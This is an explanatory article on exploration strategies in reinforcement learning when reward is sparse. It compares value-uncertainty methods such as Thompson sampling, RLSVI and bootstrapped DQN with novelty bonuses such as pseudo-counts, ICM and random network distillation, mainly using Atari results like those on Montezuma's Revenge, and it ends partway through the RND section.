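# Exploring for task value or for novelty when reward is sparse

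## What is being compared, and why does sparse reward make it hard?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. This is difficult partly because the agent has to explore, trying actions whose results it does not know instead of actions that already earn reward. A little random variation is usually enough when reward is frequent, but when reward is sparse, the agent needs another way to choose among untried options. Task-value exploration directs it to whatever could still change its choices about the task, while novelty-driven exploration directs it to whatever is unfamiliar, whether or not that bears on the task. Most of the evidence for comparing the two comes from old Atari video games, especially Montezuma's Revenge.

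### Returns, values and random actions

At each step the agent observes the state of its environment and picks an action. The environment answers with a new state and a number, the extrinsic reward, which in a game is the points just gained or lost. One run from start to finish is an episode; in an Atari game it normally ends with the player's last life. The agent learns to maximise the discounted return:

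$$G_t = \sum_{k \ge 1} \gamma^{k-1} R_{t+k}$$

Here $R_{t+k}$ is the reward that arrives $k$ steps after step $t$, and the discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. At the common setting of 0.99, a reward a hundred steps later counts about 37% as much as an immediate one. Published game scores are undiscounted totals of the points earned.

A value function estimates the expected return from a state, or from taking a particular action in a state (the Q-value). An agent with accurate Q-values could always take the action with the highest Q-value, which is the greedy choice. But while the estimates are poor, a greedy agent never tests an action it has underrated. The usual remedy is epsilon-greedy exploration, in which the agent acts at random with a small probability ε and greedily otherwise.

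In *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions*, Osband, Van Roy and colleagues (2017) call this kind of random exploration dithering and object that it ignores uncertainty. The agent keeps retrying actions that its data have already shown to be bad. Its random actions also don't form a plan, because each is independent of the last. In what they call deep exploration, the agent instead follows a course of action over many steps, perhaps giving up reward along the way, because it will learn something at the end.

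### The first room of Montezuma's Revenge

The player's character starts on a platform in an underground room. The first reward is a key. To get it, the character must climb down a ladder, cross by a rope, climb down a second ladder, jump over a skull that patrols the floor, and climb a third ladder. The character earns no points along the way. The agents in *Reinforcement Learning via Reasoning from Demonstration* (2020) identified two ways to die in this room, touching the skull and falling. After getting the key, the character must go back up and open one of two doors, which lead to the other 23 rooms of the first level.

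A direct route to the key takes about a hundred decisions. The joystick allows 18 actions, so there are 18<sup>100</sup> sequences of that length, roughly 10<sup>125</sup>. This count overstates the difficulty because a great many sequences reach the key, including ones with a brief pause on a ladder. *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration* (Salimans and Chen, 2018) gives a more useful account by dividing the route into five moves and multiplying their probabilities of success under random play. If each move had a one in ten chance, the whole route would succeed once in 100,000 attempts. The paper's figure for random play is one reward in about half a million steps.

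They also use a toy problem, the blind cliff walk, to show how fast such odds worsen. In each of N states, one action moves the agent forward and the other drops it off the cliff and back to the start. The agent gets a reward only at the far end. If it acts at random, it needs on the order of 2<sup>N</sup> steps to get any reward, which is about a million steps for 20 states and about a trillion for 40.

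Half a million steps is a small number by the field's standards. Researchers measure training in frames, the still images that make up the game's video, and agents usually choose an action every fourth frame and repeat it in between. The usual budget is 200 million frames, which is 50 million decisions, or about 38 days of continuous play. Purely random play should find roughly a hundred keys in that time.

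Standard agents still learned nothing from the rewards in Montezuma's Revenge. Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, reported average scores after 200 million frames of 0.02 for DQN, DeepMind's epsilon-greedy neural-network agent, and 0.06 for A3C, a later agent of a different design. The key is worth 100 points, so DQN was picking it up about once in 5,000 games. Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017), in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, also found that DQN occasionally reached a reward but did not learn to get it consistently. Sparse reward therefore makes learning hard in two ways. The agent rarely finds the rewarded sequence, and when it does, one success among millions of unrewarded steps gives it little to learn from. OpenAI's blog post on Salimans and Chen's work, *Learning Montezuma’s Revenge from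 a single demonstration* (2018), calls these the exploration problem and the learning problem, and describes exploration as the harder of the two in this game.

An experiment in *Beating Atari with Natural Language Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2017) supports that judgement. Plain A3C consistently scored 0, even after more than 200 million frames. When the experimenters rewarded the agent for reaching hand-picked spots in the room, it averaged 400 points and regularly left the room. The agent could handle the ladders and the skull well enough once it received rewards for partial progress.

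### Seven games and how to read their scores

Bellemare and colleagues classed an Atari game as hard if local exploration, such as epsilon-greedy, is not enough to reach a high score. They divided the hard games into ten with dense reward and seven with sparse reward: Freeway, Gravitar, Montezuma's Revenge, Pitfall, Private Eye, Solaris and Venture. Those seven became the standard test set for exploration methods.

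The classification was rough and dates from 2016. Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2021) reran the seven games with Rainbow, a stronger descendant of DQN, in *On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment*. The table gives average scores for both agents, each exploring only by epsilon-greedy. Rainbow had a quarter as much training as DQN.

| Game | DQN, 200 million frames (Bellemare and colleagues) | Rainbow, 50 million frames (Ali Taïga and colleagues) |
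|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 30.6 | 33.4 |
| Gravitar | 43 | 1,148 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0.02 | 553 |
| Pitfall | −84 | −4 |
| Private Eye | 70 | 128 |
| Solaris | 806 | 2,273 |
| Venture | 55 | 1,460 |

Ali Taïga and colleagues concluded that, outside Montezuma's Revenge, epsilon-greedy no longer fails on these games once the learning agent is strong enough. That is fair for Venture and Freeway, but too optimistic for Private Eye, where a human tester scores about 69,600, and for Pitfall, where Rainbow did little better than avoid losing points. Machado and colleagues explain that Pitfall is hard because random actions are more likely to lose points than to win them, so simple agents learn to stand still. How hard a game is to explore depends partly on the agent, so a gain credited to an exploration method may come from the base agent instead.

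Such scores depend partly on whether the game includes randomness. The original console had no source of it, so a given sequence of moves always produces the same game, and an agent can do well by memorising one. Machado and colleagues demonstrated this with the Brute, an algorithm that stores the sequences it has tried and repeats the best. After 50 million frames on the game Asterix, it averaged 6,909, compared with 3,501 for DQN. They then added sticky actions, which give the game a 25% chance at every frame of repeating the previous action in place of the new one. The Brute's score fell to 308, while DQN's fell only to 3,123. Sticky actions also lowered a famous score on Montezuma's Revenge. Salimans and Chen's agent, which practised from points along a recorded human game, scored 74,500 without them and about 10,000 with them.

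Scores can even depend on whether losing a life ends the episode. Bellemare and colleagues trained A3C with a novelty bonus on Montezuma's Revenge for 200 million frames with sticky actions. The agent averaged 142.5 points when episodes ended at each lost life and 1,127 when they ended only at the end of the game.

To compare games with different scales, researchers use human-normalised scores, where 0% is random play, 100% is a professional games tester's average, and other scores are scaled linearly. Rainbow's score of 1,148 on Gravitar comes to about 31%, and its 128 on Private Eye to under 0.2%. The tester scores date from 2015 and are still used, for example in *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026). *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (2019) put the human world records on the same scale and got a median of about 4,400%, so "above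 human" in this literature means only better than a competent tester.

### What each kind of exploration pays for, and when it stops

Task-value exploration seeks information about extrinsic value. An action that looks poor is worth trying only if its estimated value is uncertain enough that it might be the best one. The agent stops exploring when no result still consistent with its data would change its choices, which can happen long before it knows the whole environment. If two corridors are both certainly worse than a third, the agent has no reason to find out which of the two is worse. One way to explore like this is to use randomized value functions, where the agent draws a value function at random from those that fit its data and acts on it for a whole episode.

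In novelty-driven exploration, the agent maximises the extrinsic reward plus a scaled novelty bonus. The agent computes this bonus itself, and it is high in states the agent has rarely visited or predicts badly. The bonus stops once a state becomes familiar, and it does not depend on the task.

Exploring for task value and exploring for novelty can be hard to tell apart when an agent has just started, because every unfamiliar place is also a place of unknown value. They diverge later, for example in a side room with no treasure and constantly changing scenery. A novelty bonus keeps rewarding the agent for each new view, while an agent that explores for task value has no reason to return once it is confident that the room holds nothing. They also diverge in a thoroughly familiar room with two levers whose rewards are so erratic that it is still unclear which is better. A bonus for rarely seen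 rooms gives no reward there, but an agent that explores for task value continues to explore. Osband and colleagues argue more generally that count-based bonuses work well only when their measure of similarity between states suits the task, and the agent does not learn that measure from the task.

"Unbounded" curiosity means curiosity that the task does not limit, but it can still run out. The novelty bonus that Bellemare and colleagues used shrinks with the square root of the number of visits, so a state seen a hundred times earns about a tenth of what it earned after one visit. Ali Taïga and colleagues suspected that on long runs the bonus may collapse once the agent stops making progress. How long curiosity lasts depends on how many new states the agent finds in its environment. The Atari console's 1,024 bits of memory allow up to 2<sup>1024</sup> states, so an agent that treated every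 one as new would never run out, but one that groups similar screens together may run out quite early.

### Three costs that a final score can hide

An agent that explores only for task value may do worse than one that explores for novelty simply because it needs more data. Early scores can mislead in this way, as they did when Ali Taïga and colleagues compared two novelty bonuses on Montezuma's Revenge. After 10 million frames, an agent with a bonus based on visit counts averaged 232 points, and one with a bonus based on prediction error averaged 1.5. By 50 million frames, the second agent was ahead, 2,790 to 2,550. For this reason, Machado and colleagues recommend reporting scores at several points in training, and they give their own at 10, 50, 100 and 200 million frames.

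A lower final score is a different kind of loss, because further training does not recover it. It can occur when the agent finds some reward, settles on it and misses the rest. Machado and colleagues saw an older type of agent with hand-designed visual features stall in this way on Montezuma's Revenge, and attributed this to a problem with exploration. Curiosity can also lower the final score, because the novelty bonus changes what the agent is maximising. On the game H.E.R.O., Bellemare and colleagues' A3C averaged 32,613 after 200 million frames without the bonus and 15,077 with it.

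The worst outcome is that the agent never finds the reward, because it then has nothing to improve on. No finite run can prove that this will happen, since an agent that scores zero after 200 million frames might still reach a key after 200 billion. Salimans and Chen trained for 50 billion frames, 250 times the usual number. "Never" here means that the expected wait is longer than anyone will train for. In the cliff walk, the wait soon becomes that long because it keeps doubling.

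Theorists often use a single measure called regret, which is the total reward an agent loses while learning, compared with following the best policy. Regret is convenient for proofs, but over a limited period, an agent that learns late can have the same regret as one that settles on a suboptimal policy, and distinguishing them requires the whole learning curve.

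## How can an agent explore for value before it has seen any reward?

If an agent has never received reward, a value function fitted to its experience is zero everywhere, so all actions tie. Task-value exploration therefore has to start from something other than data. The methods in this section start from a prior, which is a distribution over the value functions the agent considers possible before it has tried anything. The agent draws its randomized value functions from this distribution, which narrows as results come in.

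### Thompson sampling

William R. Thompson proposed the underlying idea in 1933. In a simple example, an agent faces a row of levers that pay out at unknown rates. For each lever, the agent keeps a probability distribution over the payout rate. Before each pull, it draws one rate per lever from these distributions. It then pulls the lever with the highest draw and uses the result to update that lever's distribution.

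Suppose lever A has paid out on 6 of 10 pulls, lever B is untried, and the agent began by treating all payout rates as equally likely. The draw for B then beats the draw for A about 42% of the time, so the agent has a 42% chance of pulling B. If B fails 20 times in a row, that chance falls to about 1 in 10,000. An epsilon-greedy agent with ε = 0.1 would still pull B once in every 20 pulls on average.

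Thompson sampling only approximates task-value exploration, because the agent never calculates what a piece of information would be worth. A Bayes-optimal agent does this by planning each action around everything it might later learn, but the computation grows exponentially with the size of the problem. Osband and colleagues (2017) also concede that other methods explore much more efficiently on some problems with complex information structures.

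### Why the draw has to last a whole episode

With levers, each pull is a separate decision. In a game, an action matters mostly for where it leads, so the agent samples a complete value function and follows it greedily until the episode ends. Osband and colleagues illustrate the difference with a problem they call deep-sea exploration. The agent starts in the top left corner of a grid with N rows and N columns. It sinks one row per step, moving left or right, and the episode ends after N steps. It can reach a chest in the bottom right corner only by going right every time. Each step right along that route gives a reward of −0.01/N. The chest contains either treasure, with a reward of 1, or a bomb, with a reward of −1, with equal probability. Which of the agent's two actions moves it right varies at random from cell to cell, so it can't succeed by repeating one action.

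In this example the agent knows the layout and the penalties for moving, but not what each action does or what the chest contains. A purely greedy agent never goes to the chest, because the chest is worth zero on average and the trip carries a penalty. A myopic agent, which values only what its next step will teach it, gives up once it knows which action means "right" in the first cell, because another step right from there carries a small penalty and teaches it nothing immediately. An optimistic agent assumes the chest holds treasure until it finds out otherwise, so it goes right wherever it knows how. An agent that uses Thompson sampling draws "treasure" in half of its episodes and behaves like the optimistic agent in those.

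| Exploration method | Episodes to learn the best policy | With N = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible | (N + 1)/2 on average | 10.5 |
| Optimistic | at most N | at most 20 |
| Thompson sampling | at most 2N on average | at most 40 |
| Dithering | about 2<sup>N</sup> | about 1,050,000 |
| Myopic or purely greedy | may never learn | may never learn |

The figure for dithering is too favorable because it assumes that the agent goes right half the time. An epsilon-greedy agent that has learned the penalty for going right prefers left and goes right only when it explores at random. With ε = 0.1, it goes right on one step in 20, so the probability of going right 20 times in a row is about 10<sup>−26</sup>.

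Optimism does at least as well as random draws here, but Osband and colleagues preferred random draws because nobody had found an optimistic algorithm that was both computationally feasible and adequate for large problems.

### Randomized least-squares value iteration

Exact Thompson sampling over value functions is also infeasible for large problems, because the agent would have to maintain a probability distribution over every possible value function. Osband, Van Roy and Wen (2014), in *Generalization and Exploration via Randomized Value Functions*, proposed an approximation called randomized least-squares value iteration, or RLSVI. In the form that Osband and colleagues gave it in 2017, the agent does the following for each episode:

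1. It takes every transition it has stored (a state $s$, an action $a$, the reward $r$ and the next state $s'$) and adds a random number $z$ to the reward. The numbers come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance $v$.
2. It draws a random set of parameters, $\tilde\theta^p$, from its prior, which has variance $\lambda$.
3. It fits a value function to the altered data by least squares, first for one remaining step, then for two, and so on up to the length of the episode.
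4. It acts greedily on the result for the whole episode, stores the new transitions, and starts again with a fresh draw.

Each round of fitting in the third step solves

$$\tilde\theta_{h+1} = \arg\min_\theta \sum_{(s,a,r,s')} \Big( r + z + \max_{a'} Q_{\tilde\theta_h}(s',a') - Q_\theta(s,a) \Big)^2 + \frac{v}{\lambda}\,\big\lVert \tilde\theta^p - \theta \big\rVert^2$$

where $h$ is the number of remaining steps that the agent has already dealt with. The sum pulls the estimate towards the altered data, and the last term pulls it towards the random prior. In ordinary linear regression, this procedure gives exactly the distribution that Bayes' rule would give. It also works with models for which nobody has a formula for that distribution.

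The noise has little effect on actions that the agent has tried often, because it averages out. If the agent keeps a separate table entry for every action in every state, the noise in the estimate for an action it has tried $n$ times has variance $v/(n + v/\lambda)$. With $v = \lambda$, the standard deviation after 99 tries is a tenth of what it was at the start. Estimates for rarely tried actions vary widely from one episode to the next, and the agent tries one of these actions when its estimate is higher than those of the alternatives.

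The agent has to use the same $z$ for a given transition in every round of fitting. Suppose the agent has entered a room at the end of a long corridor only once. If the noise on that visit is positive, repeated fitting carries the high estimate back, step by step, to the start of the corridor, and the agent heads for the room. If the agent drew new noise in each round, the positive and negative values would tend to cancel before they affected the estimate at the start.

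### What the regret bound guarantees

Osband and colleagues proved an upper limit on RLSVI's expected regret with a table of values, and set it beside a lower limit that applies to any algorithm:

$$\text{RLSVI: } \tilde O\big(H\sqrt{SAHL}\big) \qquad\qquad \text{any algorithm: } \Omega\big(H\sqrt{SAL}\big)$$

$S$ is the number of states, $A$ the number of actions, $H$ the number of steps in an episode and $L$ the number of episodes. The symbol $\tilde O$ means "grows no faster than", ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, and $\Omega$ means "grows at least as fast as". Both limits grow with the square root of $L$, so running a hundred times as many episodes cuts the average loss per episode to a tenth.

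The upper and lower limits differ by a factor of $\sqrt H$, but the authors warn that this is "not an apples-to-apples comparison". The lower limit concerns the worst environment an algorithm could face. The upper limit concerns an average over environments drawn from a particular prior, for which the lower limit may not hold. In 2014, Osband and colleagues had written less cautiously that an earlier form of the upper limit matched the lower one up to logarithmic factors.

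The theorem also covers only the tabular case and assumes that the prior mean of every value is $H$, the highest possible return, so the agent starts out optimistic. This optimism seems to matter little in practice, since a prior mean of zero gave almost identical results on the deep-sea grid.

For that grid, where $H = N$, $S = N^2$ and $A = 2$, the bound suggests that learning time grows as N<sup>5</sup>. At N = 20 this is 3.2 million, more than the 2<sup>20</sup> (about 1 million) for dithering. N<sup>5</sup> is the smaller number only from N = 23, and both figures leave out constants. The bound is therefore evidence that learning time does not grow exponentially with problem length, but it is a poor guide to how long any given problem will take.

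The proof also implies that the number of episodes RLSVI needs to make near-optimal decisions grows only in proportion to the number of states. Learning the environment's full transition probabilities generally takes a number of samples that grows with the square of the number of states. In a large environment of this kind, an agent that limits its exploration to the task can therefore act almost optimally long before it could predict where its actions lead.

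### Ten heads on one network

RLSVI refits its value function to the whole history before every episode, which gets slower as the history grows. *Deep Exploration via Bootstrapped DQN* (Osband, Blundell and colleagues, 2016) avoided this by training several value functions side by side. The network processes the screen once, then splits into ten heads that each output their own Q-values. The agent picks a head at random at the start of each episode and acts greedily on that head's Q-values until the episode ends. All ten heads can learn from that episode.

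The name refers to the bootstrap, a statistical technique that estimates uncertainty by refitting a model to random resamples of the same data. In principle, each head learns from its own random half of the transitions. On Atari, however, training every head on all the data worked about as well, so the Atari agent does that. The heads still differ because they start from different random weights. Each head also learns from its own predictions of later value, so small initial differences can grow. Training takes less than 20% longer than for ordinary DQN.

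A single head can guide the agent toward a distant reward without encoding the whole route. It only needs to overestimate the value of an untried action at the edge of what the agent has explored. Learning then passes this high estimate back from state to state, as in the corridor example, until that head assigns the highest value to the first action along the route.

"Deep Exploration via Bootstrapped DQN" tested bootstrapped DQN on chains of states where the best policy is to walk to the far end. It compared the method with Thompson DQN, which picked a new head at every step, and with a version that took a majority vote of the heads. Each agent ran for 2,000 episodes with each of three random seeds. Only bootstrapped DQN continued to learn as the chains got longer.

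A rough calculation shows how much switching heads at every step hurts exploration. Suppose one head out of ten favours going right all the way along a 20-step route, and the other nine are as likely to favour left as right at any point. An agent that keeps one head per episode picks the head that favours right about once every ten episodes. An agent that switches at every step goes right with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55, so it completes the route with probability 0.55<sup>20</sup>, or about once in 156,000 episodes. The heads contain the same information in both cases, but switching turns their disagreement into random changes of direction. A majority vote also fails, because the other heads can outvote a single optimistic one.

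### A random network that never learns

The ten heads' only prior is their random starting weights, which the authors acknowledged in 2016 would not be enough in every situation. The problem is worst when reward is sparse. If every reward so far has been zero, every resample of the data contains only zero rewards, and training pushes all the heads towards predicting zero. The network may then generalise this prediction to states the agent has never visited, leaving no head that predicts a reward for going there.

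The remedy of Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, was to add a second network to each member of the ensemble. This network has random weights that never change. Member $k$ computes its values as

$$Q_k(s,a) = f_k(s,a) + p_k(s,a)$$

where $f_k$ is the network that learns and $p_k$ is the fixed random one. Training adjusts $f_k$ so that the sum fits the data. Say that $p_k$ gives 0.3 for some action and the agent finds that the action leads to nothing. Then $f_k$ learns to output −0.3 there, and the sum is zero. In places the agent hasn't visited, $f_k$ has had no chance to cancel $p_k$, so the sum remains more or less random. With 20 members, there is a good chance that one of them assigns a positive value to any given unexplored place. Whenever the agent picks that member, it heads there, even if the trip takes many steps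 and costs something along the way.

### The chain experiment

The 2018 test used the deep-sea grid without the bomb, described in the paper as a chain. Each step right carries a penalty of 0.01/N and the last one also earns 1, so the best policy earns 0.99 per episode. All other policies earn zero or less. Unlike the idealised agent of the earlier example, these agents start with no information about the layout and have to learn their values with a small neural network. The experiments covered chains from N = 5 to N = 60, with 20 ensemble members, five random seeds and up to 500,000 episodes. A chain was counted as learned once the average regret per episode fell below 0.9.

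Bootstrapped DQN without priors did much better than epsilon-greedy, but failed on the longer chains. So did a version that used the random starting weights as a prior by penalising the network for moving away from them. Only the version with fixed random networks coped with long chains, and its learning time grew roughly as N<sup>3</sup>. At N = 20 the two growth rates compare as follows, leaving out constants:

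$$2^{20} = 1{,}048{,}576 \qquad\qquad 20^3 = 8{,}000$$

This is a ratio of about 131, and at N = 60 it would be about five trillion. The N<sup>3</sup> line was drawn through the measurements, so it may not hold beyond N = 60.

A recent replication gives an idea of the missing constant. In *Bayesian Neural Networks via Dirichlet Process Priors on the Data-Generating Distribution*, Vashishtha (2026) ran the same kind of grid at N = 20 with ten random seeds. The agent with randomized priors needed about 5,210 episodes, while plain DQN never found the goal in 10,000 episodes on any seed.

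Vashishtha's own method uses a single network and needed only 602 episodes. Before each episode, the network trains on a mixture of real transitions and imaginary ones, which jump between random cells and give random rewards between 0 and 1. The learning time grew about as N<sup>1.45</sup> up to N = 50. When Vashishtha removed the imaginary transitions, leaving only resampled real data, the agent failed on all ten seeds, as Osband and colleagues would have predicted. The large improvement may not carry over to video games, because the imaginary transitions came from a complete list of the grid's cells, and no such list exists for a game's screens. The method also used the correct maximum reward.

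### Swinging up a pole

The chain has so few states that it could be solved with a table, which might explain the result, so Osband and colleagues also used a control problem with continuous positions and speeds. A pole hangs from a cart, and the agent has to swing it up by moving the cart. The agent gets a reward of 1 only while the pole is upright, nearly still and near the centre of the track. Moving the cart subtracts 0.1 from the reward. Each episode lasts 1,000 steps, or ten seconds.

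The agent with randomized priors learned to do this. Epsilon-greedy DQN, bootstrapped DQN without priors and D4PG, then a leading algorithm for continuous control, never earned any positive reward. In a similar experiment in the 2017 paper, averaged over 20 seeds, DQN learned to keep the cart still, which incurs no penalty. An ensemble of 20 members with priors learned a near-optimal swing-up. The ensemble failed when its two-layer networks were replaced with single-layer or linear ones, so exploration alone was not enough.

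The chain and pole problems were both chosen or altered to require deep exploration. They show that dithering can fail completely where randomized value functions succeed, but not how often ordinary tasks are like this. On Montezuma's Revenge, for instance, bootstrapped DQN without priors reached the first key after 20 million frames but did not learn properly from it.

### Where value uncertainty and novelty overlap

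Before any reward arrives, an agent with randomized priors goes wherever one of its random networks predicts reward. This is nearly always somewhere new, because the agent has already learned to expect no reward in familiar places. Osband and colleagues write that their agent "seeks novelty even with no observed rewards". The tabular version of RLSVI resembles novelty-seeking even more closely. The noise in its estimates doesn't depend on the rewards and shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of tries, just as a count-based novelty bonus does.

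Exploring for value and exploring for novelty differ early on in how the agent treats states it has never visited. Wahab, Kumaraswamy and White (2026), in *Value Bonuses using Ensemble Errors for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that when a novelty bonus is added to the reward, the agent has to reach a state and receive the bonus before it can learn to value that state, so the bonus encourages return visits but not the first one. Randomized priors make some unvisited states look valuable from the start, which the paper calls first-visit optimism. This means an agent that explores for value can seek out new states more directly than one that explores for novelty.

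Their own algorithm falls between the two kinds. It gives the agent a set of random value functions to predict and adds the largest prediction error to the value of each action. These functions are unrelated to the task's rewards, so the errors measure unfamiliarity. But the agent learns them the same way as its real values, so the errors also reflect where an action leads and can shrink to zero as learning proceeds. The algorithm outperformed bootstrapped DQN and two novelty bonuses on several classic exploration problems. The researchers also wanted it to be easier to use than bootstrapped DQN with priors, which needs a large ensemble and may require developers to replace their existing learning algorithm.

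A larger difference between exploring for value and exploring for novelty is how the agent generalises. Osband and colleagues give an example in which each action is a list of $d$ numbers and the reward is a weighted sum of them, plus noise. An agent that learns the weights needs on the order of $d$ measurements. An agent that uses counts has to try something within a distance ε of every possible action, which takes on the order of (1/ε)<sup>d</sup> measurements. With ten numbers and a distance of 0.1, this is about ten measurements compared with ten billion, again ignoring constants, and most of the ten billion are spent on new actions whose rewards are predictable.

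This advantage depends on having some reward to learn from. Before the first reward, the networks cannot have learned which features matter to the task, so what counts as unfamiliar depends on their design and random weights. This is about as arbitrary as a similarity measure a programmer picked for a novelty bonus.

Even so, the ensemble did far better on the chain than a DQN agent that received a bonus based on exact visit counts, whatever size of bonus Osband and colleagues tried. They suggest that such bonuses are an inefficient way to carry uncertainty back over many steps. This explanation concerns how the agent uses its uncertainty more than whether it should seek novelty. The comparison also covers only one kind of bonus, on a problem designed by the ensemble's inventors.

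The other main difference is when the agent stops exploring. At N = 20, the agent can reach 210 of the grid's cells, and the route to the treasure passes through only 20 of them. Once the agent knows that this route earns 0.99, it has reason to try another only if some ensemble member predicts more than 0.99 for it. In Vashishtha's runs, the single-network agent found the goal after about 397 episodes on average and settled on the best policy about 200 episodes later. A novelty bonus has no such threshold, although it may become too small to justify a detour.

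If there is no reward to find, the threshold stays near zero. An agent that explores for value may then visit almost everything within reach before it stops, so limiting exploration to the task saves very little.

The agent may also stop exploring too early. Vashishtha describes how thousands of unrewarded transitions can overwhelm a prior, so that the agent no longer has a reason to explore before it has found anything. His method weakens the prior according to how surprising the data are, not just how much there is. In the ensemble, the designer has to choose the size of the random networks' outputs before knowing how large or how distant the rewards are. On the pole problem, a small setting led the agent to keep the cart still and earn nothing. The effect of larger settings took longer to wear off, but Osband and colleagues expected those agents to learn the task eventually.

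## How do novelty bonuses work, and what did they achieve?

An agent with randomized value functions explores by varying its estimates of the game's reward. An agent with a novelty bonus changes the reward itself. At every step, it learns from the sum

$$r = r^{\text{ext}} + \beta\, r^{\text{int}}$$

where $r^{\text{ext}}$ is the extrinsic reward, $r^{\text{int}}$ is the novelty bonus, and β is a positive number that sets how much novelty counts. The learning algorithm can stay the same, since DQN or A3C can maximise this sum just as it would maximise points. The bonus also gives the agent something to learn from long before it finds a key.

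The drawback is that the bonus changes the problem the agent is solving. *Intrinsically-Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Yuan, 2022) describes a kind of extra reward that never changes which policy is best. The designer gives each state $s$ a fixed number $\phi(s)$ and adds $\gamma\phi(s') - \phi(s)$ to the agent's reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$. These extra rewards cancel along any route. Novelty bonuses need not have this form, so they may change which policy is best. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes shrinking β during training as one remedy.

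### Counting screens that never repeat

The simplest measure of novelty is the number of times the agent has visited a state. This works on a small grid, but in an Atari game almost every screen differs from all earlier ones by a few pixels, so nearly all of them would have a count of zero and look equally new.

Bellemare and colleagues replaced the count with a pseudo-count, which they derived from a density model. This is a model that assigns a probability to every possible screen and updates after each one. Let $\rho$ be the probability of a screen before the model trains on it once more, and $\rho'$ the probability afterwards. The pseudo-count $\hat N$ and its total $\hat n$ are the numbers that make one more visit add exactly one to each:

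$$\rho = \frac{\hat N}{\hat n}, \qquad \rho' = \frac{\hat N + 1}{\hat n + 1} \qquad\Rightarrow\qquad \hat N = \frac{\rho\,(1-\rho')}{\rho' - \rho}$$

The bonus is $1/\sqrt{\hat N}$. Suppose the model gives a screen a probability of 0.01, which rises to 0.0109 after one more visit. Then

$$\hat N = \frac{0.01 \times 0.9891}{0.0009} \approx 11, \qquad r^{\text{int}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{11}} \approx 0.30$$

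If the probability had doubled to 0.02, the pseudo-count would be just under 1 and the bonus about 1. For rare screens, the pseudo-count is roughly one divided by the proportional rise in probability, so a 9% rise means about 11 visits. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) shows that the pseudo-count is only one more than the true count when the model simply tallies four possible observations and starts each tally at one.

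The model for Atari used a cruder measure of similarity than a person would. It shrank each screen to 42 by 42 pixels in eight shades of grey, predicted each pixel from up to four neighbours above and to the left, and multiplied the probabilities. Bellemare and colleagues tested it on Freeway, where the player moves a chicken across a busy road. The pseudo-count for reaching the far side was almost zero the first time and then grew roughly in line with real crossings, so it did measure familiarity. But it was only a fraction of the true count, and the ratio between common and rare events was also inaccurate.

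In the main experiments, the full bonus was $0.05/\sqrt{\hat N + 0.01}$. A completely new screen earned 0.5, and one with a pseudo-count of 11 earned about 0.015. A bonus proportional to $1/\hat N$, without the square root, fades too fast for the usual theoretical guarantees, and it did poorly when Bellemare and colleagues compared several bonuses on 60 games.

They also proved that, for one class of density models, $1/\sqrt{\hat N}$ is never smaller than the information gain, a measure of how much an observation changes the model. This connects counting to curiosity, but the information is about which screens occur, not which actions earn points. Viteri and colleagues show that a count bonus can lead an agent away from useful information. In their example, an agent can either learn whether an alarm will ever ring or watch a display of random digits and colours, from which it learns nothing.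 Over any period of 64 steps or more, the agent earns the largest bonus by watching the display.

### Fifteen rooms in 50 million frames

Bellemare and colleagues added the bonus to a variant of DQN and ran it five times on Montezuma's Revenge. After 50 million frames, the agent had visited 15 of the first level's 24 rooms, while the same agent without the bonus had visited two. The average score with the bonus was 2,461 after 50 million frames and 3,439 after 100 million. One run consistently scored 6,600.

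This result also depended on a change to the learning target, which included the total reward the agent actually went on to collect, so a late reward could affect early value estimates immediately. Without this change, the bonus still made the agent explore much more, but the agent's value estimates soon got worse and its score fell.

Results with A3C were weaker on Montezuma's Revenge, even with more training. On other sparse-reward games, the bonus raised A3C's score from 0 to 27 on Freeway and from 205 to 246 on Gravitar. It left Venture at 0 and lowered Pitfall from −9 to −156.

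### Rewarding wrong predictions

Another way to measure novelty is to have the agent predict what its action will do and reward it when the prediction is wrong. Predicting every pixel works badly because some changes are unpredictable but irrelevant. *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of leaves moving in a breeze, which such an agent would keep being rewarded for watching.

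Their intrinsic curiosity module, or ICM, makes predictions about a summary of the screen instead. It has three parts, which all learn while the agent plays:

1. An encoder turns each screen $s$ into a list of 288 numbers, $\phi(s)$.
2. An inverse model receives the summaries of two successive screens and guesses which action the agent took between them. Training adjusts the encoder to make this guess easier, so the summary keeps what the agent's actions affect and has no reason to include the leaves.
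3. A forward model receives the current summary and the action, and predicts the next summary, $\hat\phi(s_{t+1})$.

The bonus is the forward model's squared error, with a scaling factor η:

$$r^{\text{int}}_t = \frac{\eta}{2}\,\big\lVert \hat\phi(s_{t+1}) - \phi(s_{t+1}) \big\rVert^2$$

Pathak and colleagues tested ICM in a nine-room maze built with the Doom game engine. The agent received a reward of 1 for finding a vest and nothing otherwise. When it started 270 steps from the vest, plain A3C never learned the task, while A3C with ICM succeeded every time. From 350 steps away, plain A3C and a version that predicted pixels both failed, while ICM succeeded in two of three runs. When the researchers replaced the bonus with random numbers, no agent reached the vest from 270 steps away, so the improvement came from what the bonus measured, not just from a more varied reward.

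"Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction" did not test ICM on Montezuma's Revenge. ICM's filter cannot remove randomness that the agent itself causes, for example by changing channels on a television.

### Predicting a random network

In random network distillation, or RND, the agent no longer predicts what happens next. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, gave it two neural networks that both receive the current screen. The target network, $f$, has random weights that never change. The predictor network, $\hat f$, learns to reproduce the target's output on the screens the agent meets. The bonus is the difference that remains:

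$$r^{\text{int}} = \big\lVert \hat f(s) - f(s) \big\rVert^2$$

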